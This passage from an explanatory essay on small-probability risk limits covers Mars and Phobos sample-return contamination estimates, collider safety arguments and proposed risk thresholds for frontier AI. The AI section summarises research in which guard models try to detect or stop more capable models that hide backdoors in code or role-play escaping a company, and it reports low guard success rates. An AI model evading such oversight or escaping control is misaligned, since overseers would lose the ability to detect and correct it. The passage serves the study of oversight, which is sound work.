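| Mixed into the soil of a crater | about 0.00001 | 0.0031 |
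| Survive 100,000 years of radiation | 0.14 | 0.00043 |
| Chance that the sample comes from such a crater | 0.034 | 0.000015 |

A 100-gram sample would contain an average of 1.5 millionths of a microbe, just over the limit. A 30-gram sample would contain 0.44 millionths and pass. Like the Stanford estimate for Viking, these are expected numbers of microbes, so they are upper bounds on the probability that a sample contains any.

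Nobody has data for the first row, so Fujita and colleagues, in the first JAXA paper, estimated it from microbes in the Atacama Desert and in the coldest, driest valleys of Antarctica. They considered 1 million to 1 billion cells per kilogram a reasonable range for Mars and took 100 million as their worst case. They wrote that, without evidence from Mars itself, the baseline value is "of political nature rather than of scientific".

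They did have one independent check, the composition of the Martian air. Sunlight produces carbon monoxide and hydrogen there, which microbes could use as food. If more than about 3 × 10²⁷ microbes were feeding on these gases, the air would differ from what the Curiosity rover measured. Spread evenly through the top 200 metres of the planet, that many microbes would come to about 40 million per kilogram. But microbes on Mars might live in patches or use another source of energy, so the check doesn't rule out higher densities in the rock that the Zunil impact threw out.

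The survival rate for ejection is also a compromise. Simulations showed that rock moving fast enough to reach Phobos heats up to more than 700°C, which would kill over 99 percent of the microbes in it. Yet some Martian meteorites found on Earth show no sign of such heating. Fujita and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent survive.

Several of the baseline inputs are deliberately pessimistic, so Kurosawa and colleagues also ran the calculation 100,000 times with four of them varying over their plausible ranges. For 30 grams from the top 10 centimetres, the results fell between about one in 100 billion and one in 100,000. The most likely value was about one in 100 million, but a few high results pulled the average up to 7.9 in 100 million. The average was less than a tenth of the limit.

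Both calculations assume that microbes live in Martian soil. Someone who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of this could divide every result by a hundred, but that estimate would be as much a guess as the number of microbes.

### Microbes fired from a gun

The survival rate for hitting Phobos, which comes from SterLim's experiments, reduces the estimate far more than either of the other two survival rates. The researchers loaded microbes into a small hole drilled in the back of a 3-millimetre-wide basalt cylinder, then fired the cylinder from a gas gun into imitation Phobos soil. They tested three kinds of bacteria and a virus. At any given speed, the fraction that survived varied by many powers of ten from shot to shot.

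SterLim estimated that most Martian rock would hit Phobos at less than 2 kilometres a second and took the survival rate to be 10 percent. The JAXA team disagreed about the speed. Zunil's debris flew west and the moons orbit towards the east, so they would have met almost head-on, mostly at more than 2 kilometres a second. SterLim's tests hardly went that fast, so Kurosawa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and extended it:

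surviving fraction = exp(−0.0000095 × V^1.8)

Here V is the speed in metres a second. The curve gives 9 percent survival at 1 kilometre a second, about one in 4,000 at 2, and 3 in 100 million at 3. The exponent of 1.8 is an assumption about how much of the energy turns into heat. An exponent of 4.3 fit the data best, but Kurosawa and colleagues rejected it as unrealistic and noted that 1.8 leaves more survivors.

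If the survival rate were 10 percent at every speed, the baseline result for a 30-gram sample would rise by a factor of about 3,400, to 1.5 in 1,000. That rate is surely too high for the fastest rocks, but the increase shows how heavily the result depends on a survival curve that nobody has tested at the relevant speeds.

The teams also differed at other steps:

| Step | SterLim | JAXA team |
|---|---|---|
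| Microbes per kilogram of Martian soil | 100,000, 10 million or 10 billion | 100 million at worst |
| Survive being thrown off Mars | All | 10 percent |
| Rock reaching Phobos | 1.6 million kg over 10 million years | 2 million kg from Zunil alone |
| Survive hitting Phobos | 10 percent | 0.003 percent on average |
| Share of the rock that stays where it lands | 78 percent | 22 percent |
| Where the microbes end up | Evenly over the surface | Almost all in scattered craters |

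When the committee met in 2018, the JAXA team's figure for the rock reaching Phobos was 50 million kilograms, and the committee couldn't work out why it was so much higher than SterLim's.

### Ten or a hundred times as many microbes

The estimate multiplies the number of microbes in Martian soil by other factors, so ten times as many microbes make the estimate ten times as high. The table uses this proportion to scale the averages from the 100,000 runs, which centre on about 30 million microbes per kilogram.

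| Microbes in Martian soil | 30 g from the top 10 cm | 100 g from the top 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as many | 0.0008 in a million | 0.003 in a million |
| A tenth as many | 0.008 in a million | 0.03 in a million |
| As assumed | 0.08 in a million | 0.26 in a million |
| Ten times as many | 0.8 in a million | 2.6 in a million |
| A hundred times as many | 8 in a million | 26 in a million |

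With ten times as many microbes, the smaller sample only just passes and the larger one fails. With a hundred times as many, both fail. Both increases are well within the uncertainty. The National Academies cite counts of 200 million to 10 billion cells per kilogram in the Atacama, roughly 6 to 300 times the central value, and of 1.4 to 5.7 million in Antarctic permafrost, roughly a twentieth to a fifth of it. Whether the mission complies can therefore depend on which desert Mars resembles. The committee preferred the lower figures because much of the life in Atacama soil depends on bacteria that live on sunlight, and these bacteria would be unlikely to survive the ultraviolet light on the Martian surface.

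The result can also exceed the limit with no change in the soil. If rocks as small as 3 centimetres can escape from Mars, the craters on Phobos cover five times as much of its surface. If Martian microbes tolerate radiation six times as well as the toughest organism SterLim tested, about five times as many survive. Together, these raise the average for 30 grams to about 2 in a million.

### What the committee made of it

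SterLim first recommended an unrestricted return. Between the committee's two meetings it switched to a restricted return, because an impact that left a large young crater nobody had noticed might have sent more material to Phobos. SterLim wanted more than 99.9999 percent confidence that no such crater existed. The JAXA team told the committee that it couldn't say whether the probability was above or below one in a million, mainly because nobody knows how many microbes Martian soil contains.

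The committee thought it highly unlikely that a crater had been overlooked. Kurosawa and colleagues give a better reason not to worry about one. A crater the size of Zunil forms about once in a million years, so the chance that one formed in the last 100 years is about one in 10,000. Even after such an impact, a sample covering 3 square centimetres would have only about a 2 in 10,000 chance of containing a living microbe. The chance of both is about 2 in 100 million. SterLim had applied the limit to one step, although the limit covers the whole sequence of events.

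The committee criticized the gun experiments more strongly. The hot gas that drove the projectile might have killed microbes before impact, and fragments from the back of the cylinder, where the microbes were, could easily have been lost. Either problem would make survival look lower than it was. The committee called it "ill-advised" to extend the results to higher speeds. In the radiation tests, SterLim had dried its organisms on aluminium, which increases the damage from gamma rays, so those results may also understate survival.

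The committee nevertheless found the two studies convincing evidence that a great many microbes would die on the way, and it recommended an unrestricted return. It gave two further reasons. The first was drying, which both teams had left out. The surface of Phobos can warm above freezing during the day, and in a vacuum this dries out and kills even the hardiest microbes within months. But the committee also said that the warming reaches only about the top centimetre and has little effect below 2 centimetres, and JAXA wants to sample deeper than that. The second was the comparison with meteorites, which doesn't need an estimate of how many microbes Mars has.

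The committee also recommended the same rules for both moons. In the JAXA calculation, Deimos receives about 2 percent as much Martian rock as Phobos but ends up with more living microbes, 63 million compared with 38 million, because the rock hits it more slowly. The committee didn't trust the impact data enough to base separate rules on this difference.

### The comparison with meteorites

Rock from Mars has been falling on Earth for billions of years. The committee estimated that about 15 Martian rocks, weighing around 100 kilograms in total, still arrive each year, mostly unnoticed in the oceans or countryside. If Martian microbes can survive a trip through space, they have presumably been reaching Earth all along.

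The committee first compared masses. Martian material makes up at most 100 parts per million of the soil on Phobos, so a 100-gram sample would contain about 10 milligrams of it. The Zunil impact threw about 20 billion kilograms of rock clear of Mars, and about 0.5 percent of that, or 100 million kilograms, hit Earth within a million years. That is 10 trillion times as much Martian material as the mission would bring back.

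The estimate of how many microbes would survive assumes that Zunil is a million years old. About one in 10,000 would survive hitting Phobos, and one in 10,000 of those would survive the radiation, which leaves one in 100 million. Among microbes heading for Earth, about one in 100 would arrive soon enough to escape most of the radiation, and at least one in ten of those would survive entry into the atmosphere, which leaves one in 1,000. Given these survival rates and the difference in mass, the sample would contain about 10⁻¹⁸ times as many living microbes as meteorites from Zunil have already brought to Earth.

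Most of those microbes would have arrived long ago, so the committee also considered the last 50 years. It concluded that meteorites had brought a billion times as many living microbes in that time as the sample would. That ratio seems too high, because the committee assumed that as much rock fell in 50,000 years as in a million. At 100 kilograms of rock a year, and with the committee's survival rates for rocks arriving now, the ratio is about 50 million. Even if this were too high by a factor of a million, meteorites would still have brought more living microbes than the sample would.

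The argument is strong because its most uncertain input cancels out. If Martian soil holds a hundred times as many microbes as the teams assumed, both the sample and the meteorites carry a hundred times as many. But the argument shows only that the mission would add almost nothing to an existing exposure, while the limit requires the chance of a living microbe in the sample to be below one in a million. If the microbe count were high enough, the sample could exceed the limit and still carry a negligible number of microbes compared with the meteorites.

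It also assumes that the same kinds of organism reach Earth and Phobos. Rock must leave Mars at more than 5 kilometres a second to escape the planet, compared with 3.8 to reach Phobos, and the Martian meteorites in collections are all hard igneous rocks. Soft sediment might survive the launch to Phobos but not the faster launch needed to reach Earth. The committee thought the difference in speed reduced the flow of microbes to Earth only modestly.

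The committee rejected the comparison for samples from Mars itself. Perseverance's samples come from places chosen for possible signs of life, and nothing would have smashed, heated or irradiated them on the way. Material containing ice or liquid water might never survive the trip as a meteorite, so Earth may have had no earlier exposure to any life in it. The committee said that none of its recommendations apply to Mars sample return.

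### Before the samples come back

*Mars* (2021), a survey of open questions about the planet, gives the mission's planned launch date as 2024, but JAXA later postponed the launch to 2026. No spacecraft has yet returned anything from Phobos. *Mars* also reports that COSPAR strongly recommends a new evaluation before the samples reach Earth, so the 2019 classification is provisional.

By then JAXA will know how much material the spacecraft collected, how deep it dug and what the site looked like. The site could matter most. Kurosawa and colleagues calculated that if the spacecraft avoids the craters made by Martian rocks, it could sample about 900 square centimetres of Phobos, to any depth, before reaching the limit. But the number of microbes in Martian soil will probably still be a guess.

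## Whether a very small probability can be defended without observed cases

Space agencies may bring samples back from Mars only once or a few times, which is too few to confirm that the chance of a release was one in a million. The figure therefore depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) how well an argument can support a very small probability when a mistake could be catastrophic. Their main example was the safety of particle colliders, which some critics feared might destroy the Earth.

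### The chance that the argument is wrong

An engineer who calculates a one in a million chance of release has calculated the chance of release if the argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The engineer supplies only P(X | A).

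Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of release if it does. The flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the total is about twice the claimed figure. The total rises quickly if a flaw is likelier or more dangerous:

| Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of release if there is one | Total chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
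| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,001 in a million |

A smaller calculated probability hardly helps. If engineers improved the design until the same kind of calculation gave 1 in a billion, the total in the first row would fall only from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. They would do better to look for mistakes, or to add protection that works even if the calculation is wrong.

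The correction matters less for larger probabilities. Adding one in a million to Europa Clipper's best estimate of 2.25 in 100,000 raises it by about 4 percent. But suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the team is badly wrong about Europa's ice and any crash would contaminate the ocean. Clipper has a 1.25 percent chance of hitting Europa, so the total becomes about 1.5 in 10,000, which is over the limit. If the chance of that mistake is 1 in 200, the total is 0.85 in 10,000, and the mission complies. Reviewers would have to decide whether they are 99 or 99.5 percent sure of the geology, and nobody can judge their own confidence that finely.

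### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common flaws are. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical analysis suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill.

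An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

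Planetary protection has had all three kinds of failure. Sagan and Coleman's limits were 2.3 times too high because of a mistake with logarithms. Their model treated the fates of microbes as independent, which Harrison and North showed to be unreasonable. Estimates of growth on Mars published over 14 years differed by up to ten orders of magnitude, so most of them must have been badly wrong. With this record, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic.

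But not every flaw is dangerous. For example, if the later growth estimates are right, the early ones erred on the side of caution. The formula requires the chance of a flaw large enough to matter and the risk if there is one, and retraction rates measure neither. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give the risk if the argument fails.

They argue that correcting a flaw is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher when an estimate is close to zero. This is convincing for a best estimate, but less so for a figure built from pessimistic inputs. The JAXA team's baseline for a 30-gram sample from Phobos was 0.44 in a million, and the average fell to 0.08 in a million when the team let four inputs vary over their plausible ranges.

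Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. They accept that some very small probabilities are reliable, such as those used to run lotteries. A lottery machine might be biased without anyone noticing, but any particular ticket would still be very unlikely to win. Mars samples differ from both examples because people can describe how a release might do harm but can't calculate how likely that is.

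### Adding a second argument

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

A related analysis, based on collisions in space and the survival of stars, put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the limit it put on the risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the safety case. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so Earth's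 survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

The comparison between Phobos samples and meteorites has the same form as the cosmic-ray argument and a similar weakness, since the natural event may differ from the artificial one. Cosmic rays would produce fast-moving strangelets, whereas a collider could produce slow ones that are more likely to react with matter. Likewise, Martian meteorites went through heat and radiation that rock in a sealed tube would avoid. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies to any Martian microbe that could have wiped out humanity's ancestors, but not to lesser harms, which would have left survivors to notice them.

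A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done any harm the collider's could do. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

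If each of these reasons had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong once in a million cases. But if there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 1 in 1,000. The two arguments about Phobos are partly independent, because only the transport calculation uses the number of microbes in Martian soil. But both depend on estimates of how many microbes survive.

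*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could be sure enough of the argument to justify that number. The figure adds nothing to the statement that physicists know of no way for the disaster to happen.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it neutrally. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several powers of ten.

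### Choosing a limit from the losses

Even a reliable estimate is useful only if there is a sensible limit to compare it with. American Scientist's *Infecting Other Worlds* (2001) calls Sagan and Coleman's target of 99.9 percent arbitrary. It also reports that several members of the group that set Europa's limit of one in ten thousand, including its chair, said the number was a compromise between the members' subjective judgments. The group added the reference to COSPAR's 1964 resolution later, to make the number look more objective. A compromise may be a reasonable way to choose a limit, but readers can't evaluate the group's reasons if it publishes different ones.

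Steg and Cornell offered a reason that readers can check: tighten the limit only while the harm prevented is worth more than the cost. A short calculation roughly reproduces their result that a tenfold stricter limit was worth a one-mission delay only if contamination was about 99 times as bad as losing all the data. For 30 landers and a growth probability of 1 in 100, cutting the chance of an organism aboard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the total chance of contamination by 30 × 0.0009 × 0.01, or 0.00027. Suppose this delays the programme by one mission. If all the data are worth 100 and every mission is equally valuable, the lost mission is worth 3.33. It had an 81 percent chance of success, so the expected cost is 2.7. The delay is worthwhile if:

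loss from contamination × 0.00027 > 2.7

Contamination must therefore be about 10,000 units bad. The full model's figure is slightly lower because contamination also spoils later results.

Steg and Cornell also considered missions of unequal value. The table shows how bad contamination must be to justify a one-mission delay:

| Change in the permitted chance of an organism aboard | Later missions worth more | All worth the same | Earlier missions worth more |
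|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Always justified | 59 | 740 |
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 956 | 7,473 |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 588 | 9,923 | 74,808 |

They thought it best to value early missions more, since later missions build on their results. With that weighting, the last change is worthwhile only if contamination is about 750 times as bad as learning nothing from any of the landers.

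This supports their claim that the standard might be too strict if meeting it delayed the programme. It doesn't establish the right limit, because a limit based on losses is as uncertain as the estimate of growth it depends on. If missions were of equal value and the probability of growth were one in a million, the figure NASA later used for Viking, contamination would have to be about a million times as bad as losing all the data. If growth were almost certain, as Jaffe thought, contamination would need to be only as bad as losing the data.

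It also depends on what people want from Mars. Levinthal and colleagues wanted NASA to estimate the planet's total value, including uses other than science. They based their proposal on a decision tree that other analysts had built for NASA's planned Mars missions. The tree gave each choice a cost and each outcome a probability and a value. A pilot version had four lander designs and 60 decision points, and a fuller version had 14 kinds of mission and about 3,000 decision points. Neither version accounted for quarantine yet.

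Levinthal and colleagues doubted that such a calculation could settle every question. They asked how anyone could choose between certain mortal danger to a few astronauts and an unknown, possibly fatal, danger to everyone else. The two probabilities differed so much in precision that it might be impossible to justify a choice until experiments narrowed the gap. They also asked whose gains and whose risks should count. Scientists would gain most from Mars samples, but an accident could harm people who had no part in the decision.

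### How small a risk of global catastrophe must be

Regulators have more precedents when the possible loss is human life. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) used those precedents to ask how unlikely an experiment must be to end life on Earth before it may go ahead.

One group of physicists had put the risk of catastrophe from ten years of the Brookhaven collider below 2 in 100 million and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got an expected 120 deaths. Kent argued that nobody would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. To keep the expected number of deaths well below one, the probability must be well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

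He got a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that might kill about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing by a world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. If future people count equally, and 10 billion people at a time live 100-year lives for the next billion years, the loss is 10¹⁷ lives and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

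The limit for Mars samples covers only the chance of a release. The table shows what else must be true for the mission to meet Kent's limits if the chance of release is exactly one in a million and the whole risk falls within one year:

| Basis for the limit | Greatest chance of catastrophe | Greatest chance that a release kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One expected death | 1.6 in 10 billion | 1 in 6,000 |
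| British policy on nuclear waste | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in a billion |
| The same policy, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

The European Science Foundation's study group thought it would be very difficult to establish a Martian organism on Earth even on purpose. If that means a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the mission barely meets the loosest of these limits and misses the next by a factor of 100,000. Whether one in a million is strict enough therefore depends on the chance that a release would kill everyone, which the group believed nobody could calculate.

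Kent's limits are also very hard to meet by argument. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed must be below 10⁻¹² to keep the total below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent had already written in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the result could be a global catastrophe. Anyone who accepts both Kent's limits and the argument by Ord and colleagues would have to find several independent reasons to think an experiment safe, or stop it.

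Kent considered the objection that such strict limits would stop too much research. He thought that scientists could often reduce a specific risk much further if they took the problem seriously, and that some experiments might have to wait. He also accepted that benefits count, since research may save lives. But anyone who uses the benefits to justify the research has to argue that the risk is worth taking, and can no longer call it negligible.

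Some people involved in collider policy suggested comparing the risk with the roughly one-in-a-billion annual chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. Kent objected that the fact that everyone eventually dies of something doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year. An article in American Scientist proposed a similar test for planetary protection, that missions do no harm if they are much less likely to infect another world than natural exchanges of rock are. Kent's objection is weaker here. Asteroid impacts provide no evidence about strangelets, but if rocks have been carrying living microbes between two planets for billions of years, another delivery of the same kinds of microbe probably changes little.

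Kent wanted people to agree on limits before an experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it. Without an agreed limit, physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. Planetary protection has set limits in advance since 1964, which makes it harder to call a weak bound comfortable. But the people who set those limits were less independent than Kent wanted, because they often worked for space agencies or wanted the missions to fly.

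Agreeing on a number does not remove the need for a calculation. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Kent found no such calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably invented the figure.

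### Using the number as a target or an index

A number can be useful even if it is not a true probability. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) presents a review of the sample-return limits. The reviewers kept the limit of one in a million, calling it "a practical convention". They thought samples from the planned mission posed less risk than material from deeper underground would, but saw no reason to relax the requirement. If scientists confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples returned, the reviewers would want the probability limit re-examined immediately.

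As a design target, the number gives engineers a reason to add a second vessel or do without a parachute. Even if the true chance of release is one in 100,000, they may still have built a much safer capsule than they would have without a target. But the target can't support a public claim that the risk is one in a million. A design target and a risk estimate are easy to confuse. The slides call the figure a "risk threshold", although the 2012 study group insisted that its level of assurance was not the same as an acceptable level of risk.

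Harrison and North allowed that COSPAR's limit might be only an agreed index of the threat. If so, countries can apply the same rule without agreeing about life on Mars. But multiplying an index by a loss is meaningless, so officials who defend a limit this way can't also use it to calculate expected deaths or to show that the benefits of a delay outweigh its drawbacks.

Another defence is that a calculation shows its assumptions. Readers can see which inputs to Clipper's estimate changed and ask for the evidence, which they couldn't do if officials had only judged the risk to be "low". But published assumptions can still be biased. Ord and colleagues warn that people who have a desired result in mind tend to reach it, and the participants who changed Clipper's inputs knew that the mission was failing its limit. A calculation also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to include.

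*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that decision-makers often have to extract imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but not a reason to believe that experts can tell a probability of one in a million from one in ten million.

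The estimates are more reliable for comparing designs, because shared errors can cancel out. Halving Clipper's chance of hitting Europa halves the estimated risk, whatever the age of the ice. A lander that releases 300 spores is about ten times as risky as one that releases 30 at the same kind of site, provided each spore's chance of growing is low and independent of the others.

The errors don't cancel if the designs differ in the uncertain factor. Suppose one lander releases 30 spores at a polar cap, and another releases 300,000 on ordinary ground. With the National Research Council's growth values from 1978, the first lander's risk is 3 in a million and the second's is 3 in 100,000, so the first looks ten times safer. If the chance of growth at the polar site is really 1 in 10,000, the first lander's risk is 3 in 1,000, a hundred times that of the second.

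## Probability limits proposed for AI

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Some researchers want these frameworks to include limits like those on spacecraft. Such a limit, called a risk threshold, specifies the probability and severity of a harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold instead specifies something an AI system can do, such as give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds, which are easier to measure.

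### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of the harm people want to avoid. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such an increase reliably. The paper therefore advises companies to choose risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base decisions mainly on capability tests, with the risk thresholds as a further consideration.

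As an invented example of the conversion, suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. Its advisers expect 20 groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help, and estimate that each has a 1 in 100 chance of managing the parts the model can't help with, such as obtaining materials. If the model raises a group's chance of completing the other parts by u, the added annual risk is about 20 × 0.01 × u, so u must be at most 1 in 2,000 to stay within the limit.

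The company could test this by asking volunteers to attempt harmless versions of those parts. Even if every volunteer failed, the company would need about 6,000 of them to be 95 percent confident that the chance of success was below 1 in 2,000. If the advisers expected only two groups a year, the limit on u would be 1 in 200, and about 600 volunteers would be enough. The limit therefore depends on the advisers' estimate of the number of groups. Jaffe's calculation for Venus had the same weakness, since its requirement depended on a number that nobody had measured.

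### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction from AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell said the risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He reasoned that the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

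Russell also thinks a company should show, before it deploys a system, that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold, Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. In a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell likewise said that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators. Sagan and colleagues had similarly placed the burden of proof on people who wanted looser rules for Mars.

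In a world of 8 billion people, the limit allows an average of 80 deaths a year. It is about 60 times the loosest limit Kent derived for particle colliders, and ten times the annual asteroid risk in the comparison that Kent rejected.

Russell contrasted his figure with estimates from experts and executives, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent, and said he didn't know where they came from. Koch reports that some chief executives acknowledge a risk close to one in ten. If that were an annual risk, it would be 10 million times Russell's limit. If it covered a century, it would be about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 100,000 times the limit. A one in ten chance of catastrophe would exceed any limit that planetary protection has used, so people who believe these estimates don't need to settle the exact limit.

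### Tegmark's Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped to find the gap in the collider safety case, has worked on estimating the risk from AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control, but proposes no upper limit for it. The name refers to the story about Arthur Compton and the first atomic test. The paper calls the story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Kent's version.

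The researchers had AI models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop or detect a usually more capable opponent. They rated each model's skill with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the guard's score is G and the opponent's is H, then:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent at a game therefore wins about one time in 11. The researchers also fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability.

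They used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they do in the Sagan–Coleman formula. Splitting the gap in ability into smaller steps can help if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer succeeds half the time against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with ability. Two steps of 200 points then each succeed 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. But if equally able players are evenly matched, splitting the same 400-point gap in two lowers the chance of success from 9 percent to 6 percent.

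The table gives the estimated success rates for a 400-point difference in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

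The result for debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Engels and colleagues don't treat the failure rates as estimates of the Compton constant. Estimating it would require more realistic tests. In the wargames, for example, the models only role-played escaping.

To meet Russell's limit in a single game, a guard would have to be 3,200 points stronger than the system it was watching. The researchers ran 50 wargames for each pair of models. Even if the guard won all 50, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it failed less than 6 percent of the time. Repeated games cannot verify a limit of one in 100 million, just as repeated landings cannot verify a limit of one in a million for a Mars capsule.

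### Whether a limit needs accident data

The Frontier Model Forum objects that aviation regulators could base their limits on empirical data and well-understood failures, while AI has no comparable record, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The forum thinks risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if risks could be estimated reliably.

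The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with the paper by Koessler and colleagues, reports similar objections from a meeting at the AI Action Summit. Participants from industry, government and research noted that AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The aviation example is less clear-cut than the forum suggests, because regulators used an arbitrary assumption to divide their total among possible failures. Still, they can check the total against later accidents. Planetary protection is a better precedent for setting a limit without data, because COSPAR adopted its first limits before anyone had observed contamination. But this answers only half of the objection, because engineers still needed evidence to show that they met COSPAR's limit of one in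 a thousand, and they had almost none on whether microbes would grow on Mars.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that AI's lack of objective probabilities sets it apart from other risks only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. The paper also addresses the worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost anything that someone claims could do enough harm. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reasoning supports acting on rough estimates when they are high, but it gives less support to a limit of one in 100 million, because a regulator would have to trust a developer's claim that the risk is that low.

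### Estimates built from scenarios

Risk modelling can be used to estimate harms that have no accident record. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide it into two parts in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Analysts first lay out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can come from tests, incidents, or experts whose judgement has been checked on questions with known answers. Chamberlain's diagrams for the cancelled Mars mission worked in much the same way.

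On this view, a capability score is an input to a risk model. It doesn't measure how attackers behave, which targets they choose, or what else they need to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on risk estimation, such as documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly measured capabilities. Published scenarios usually covered a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom included every step from hazard to harm.

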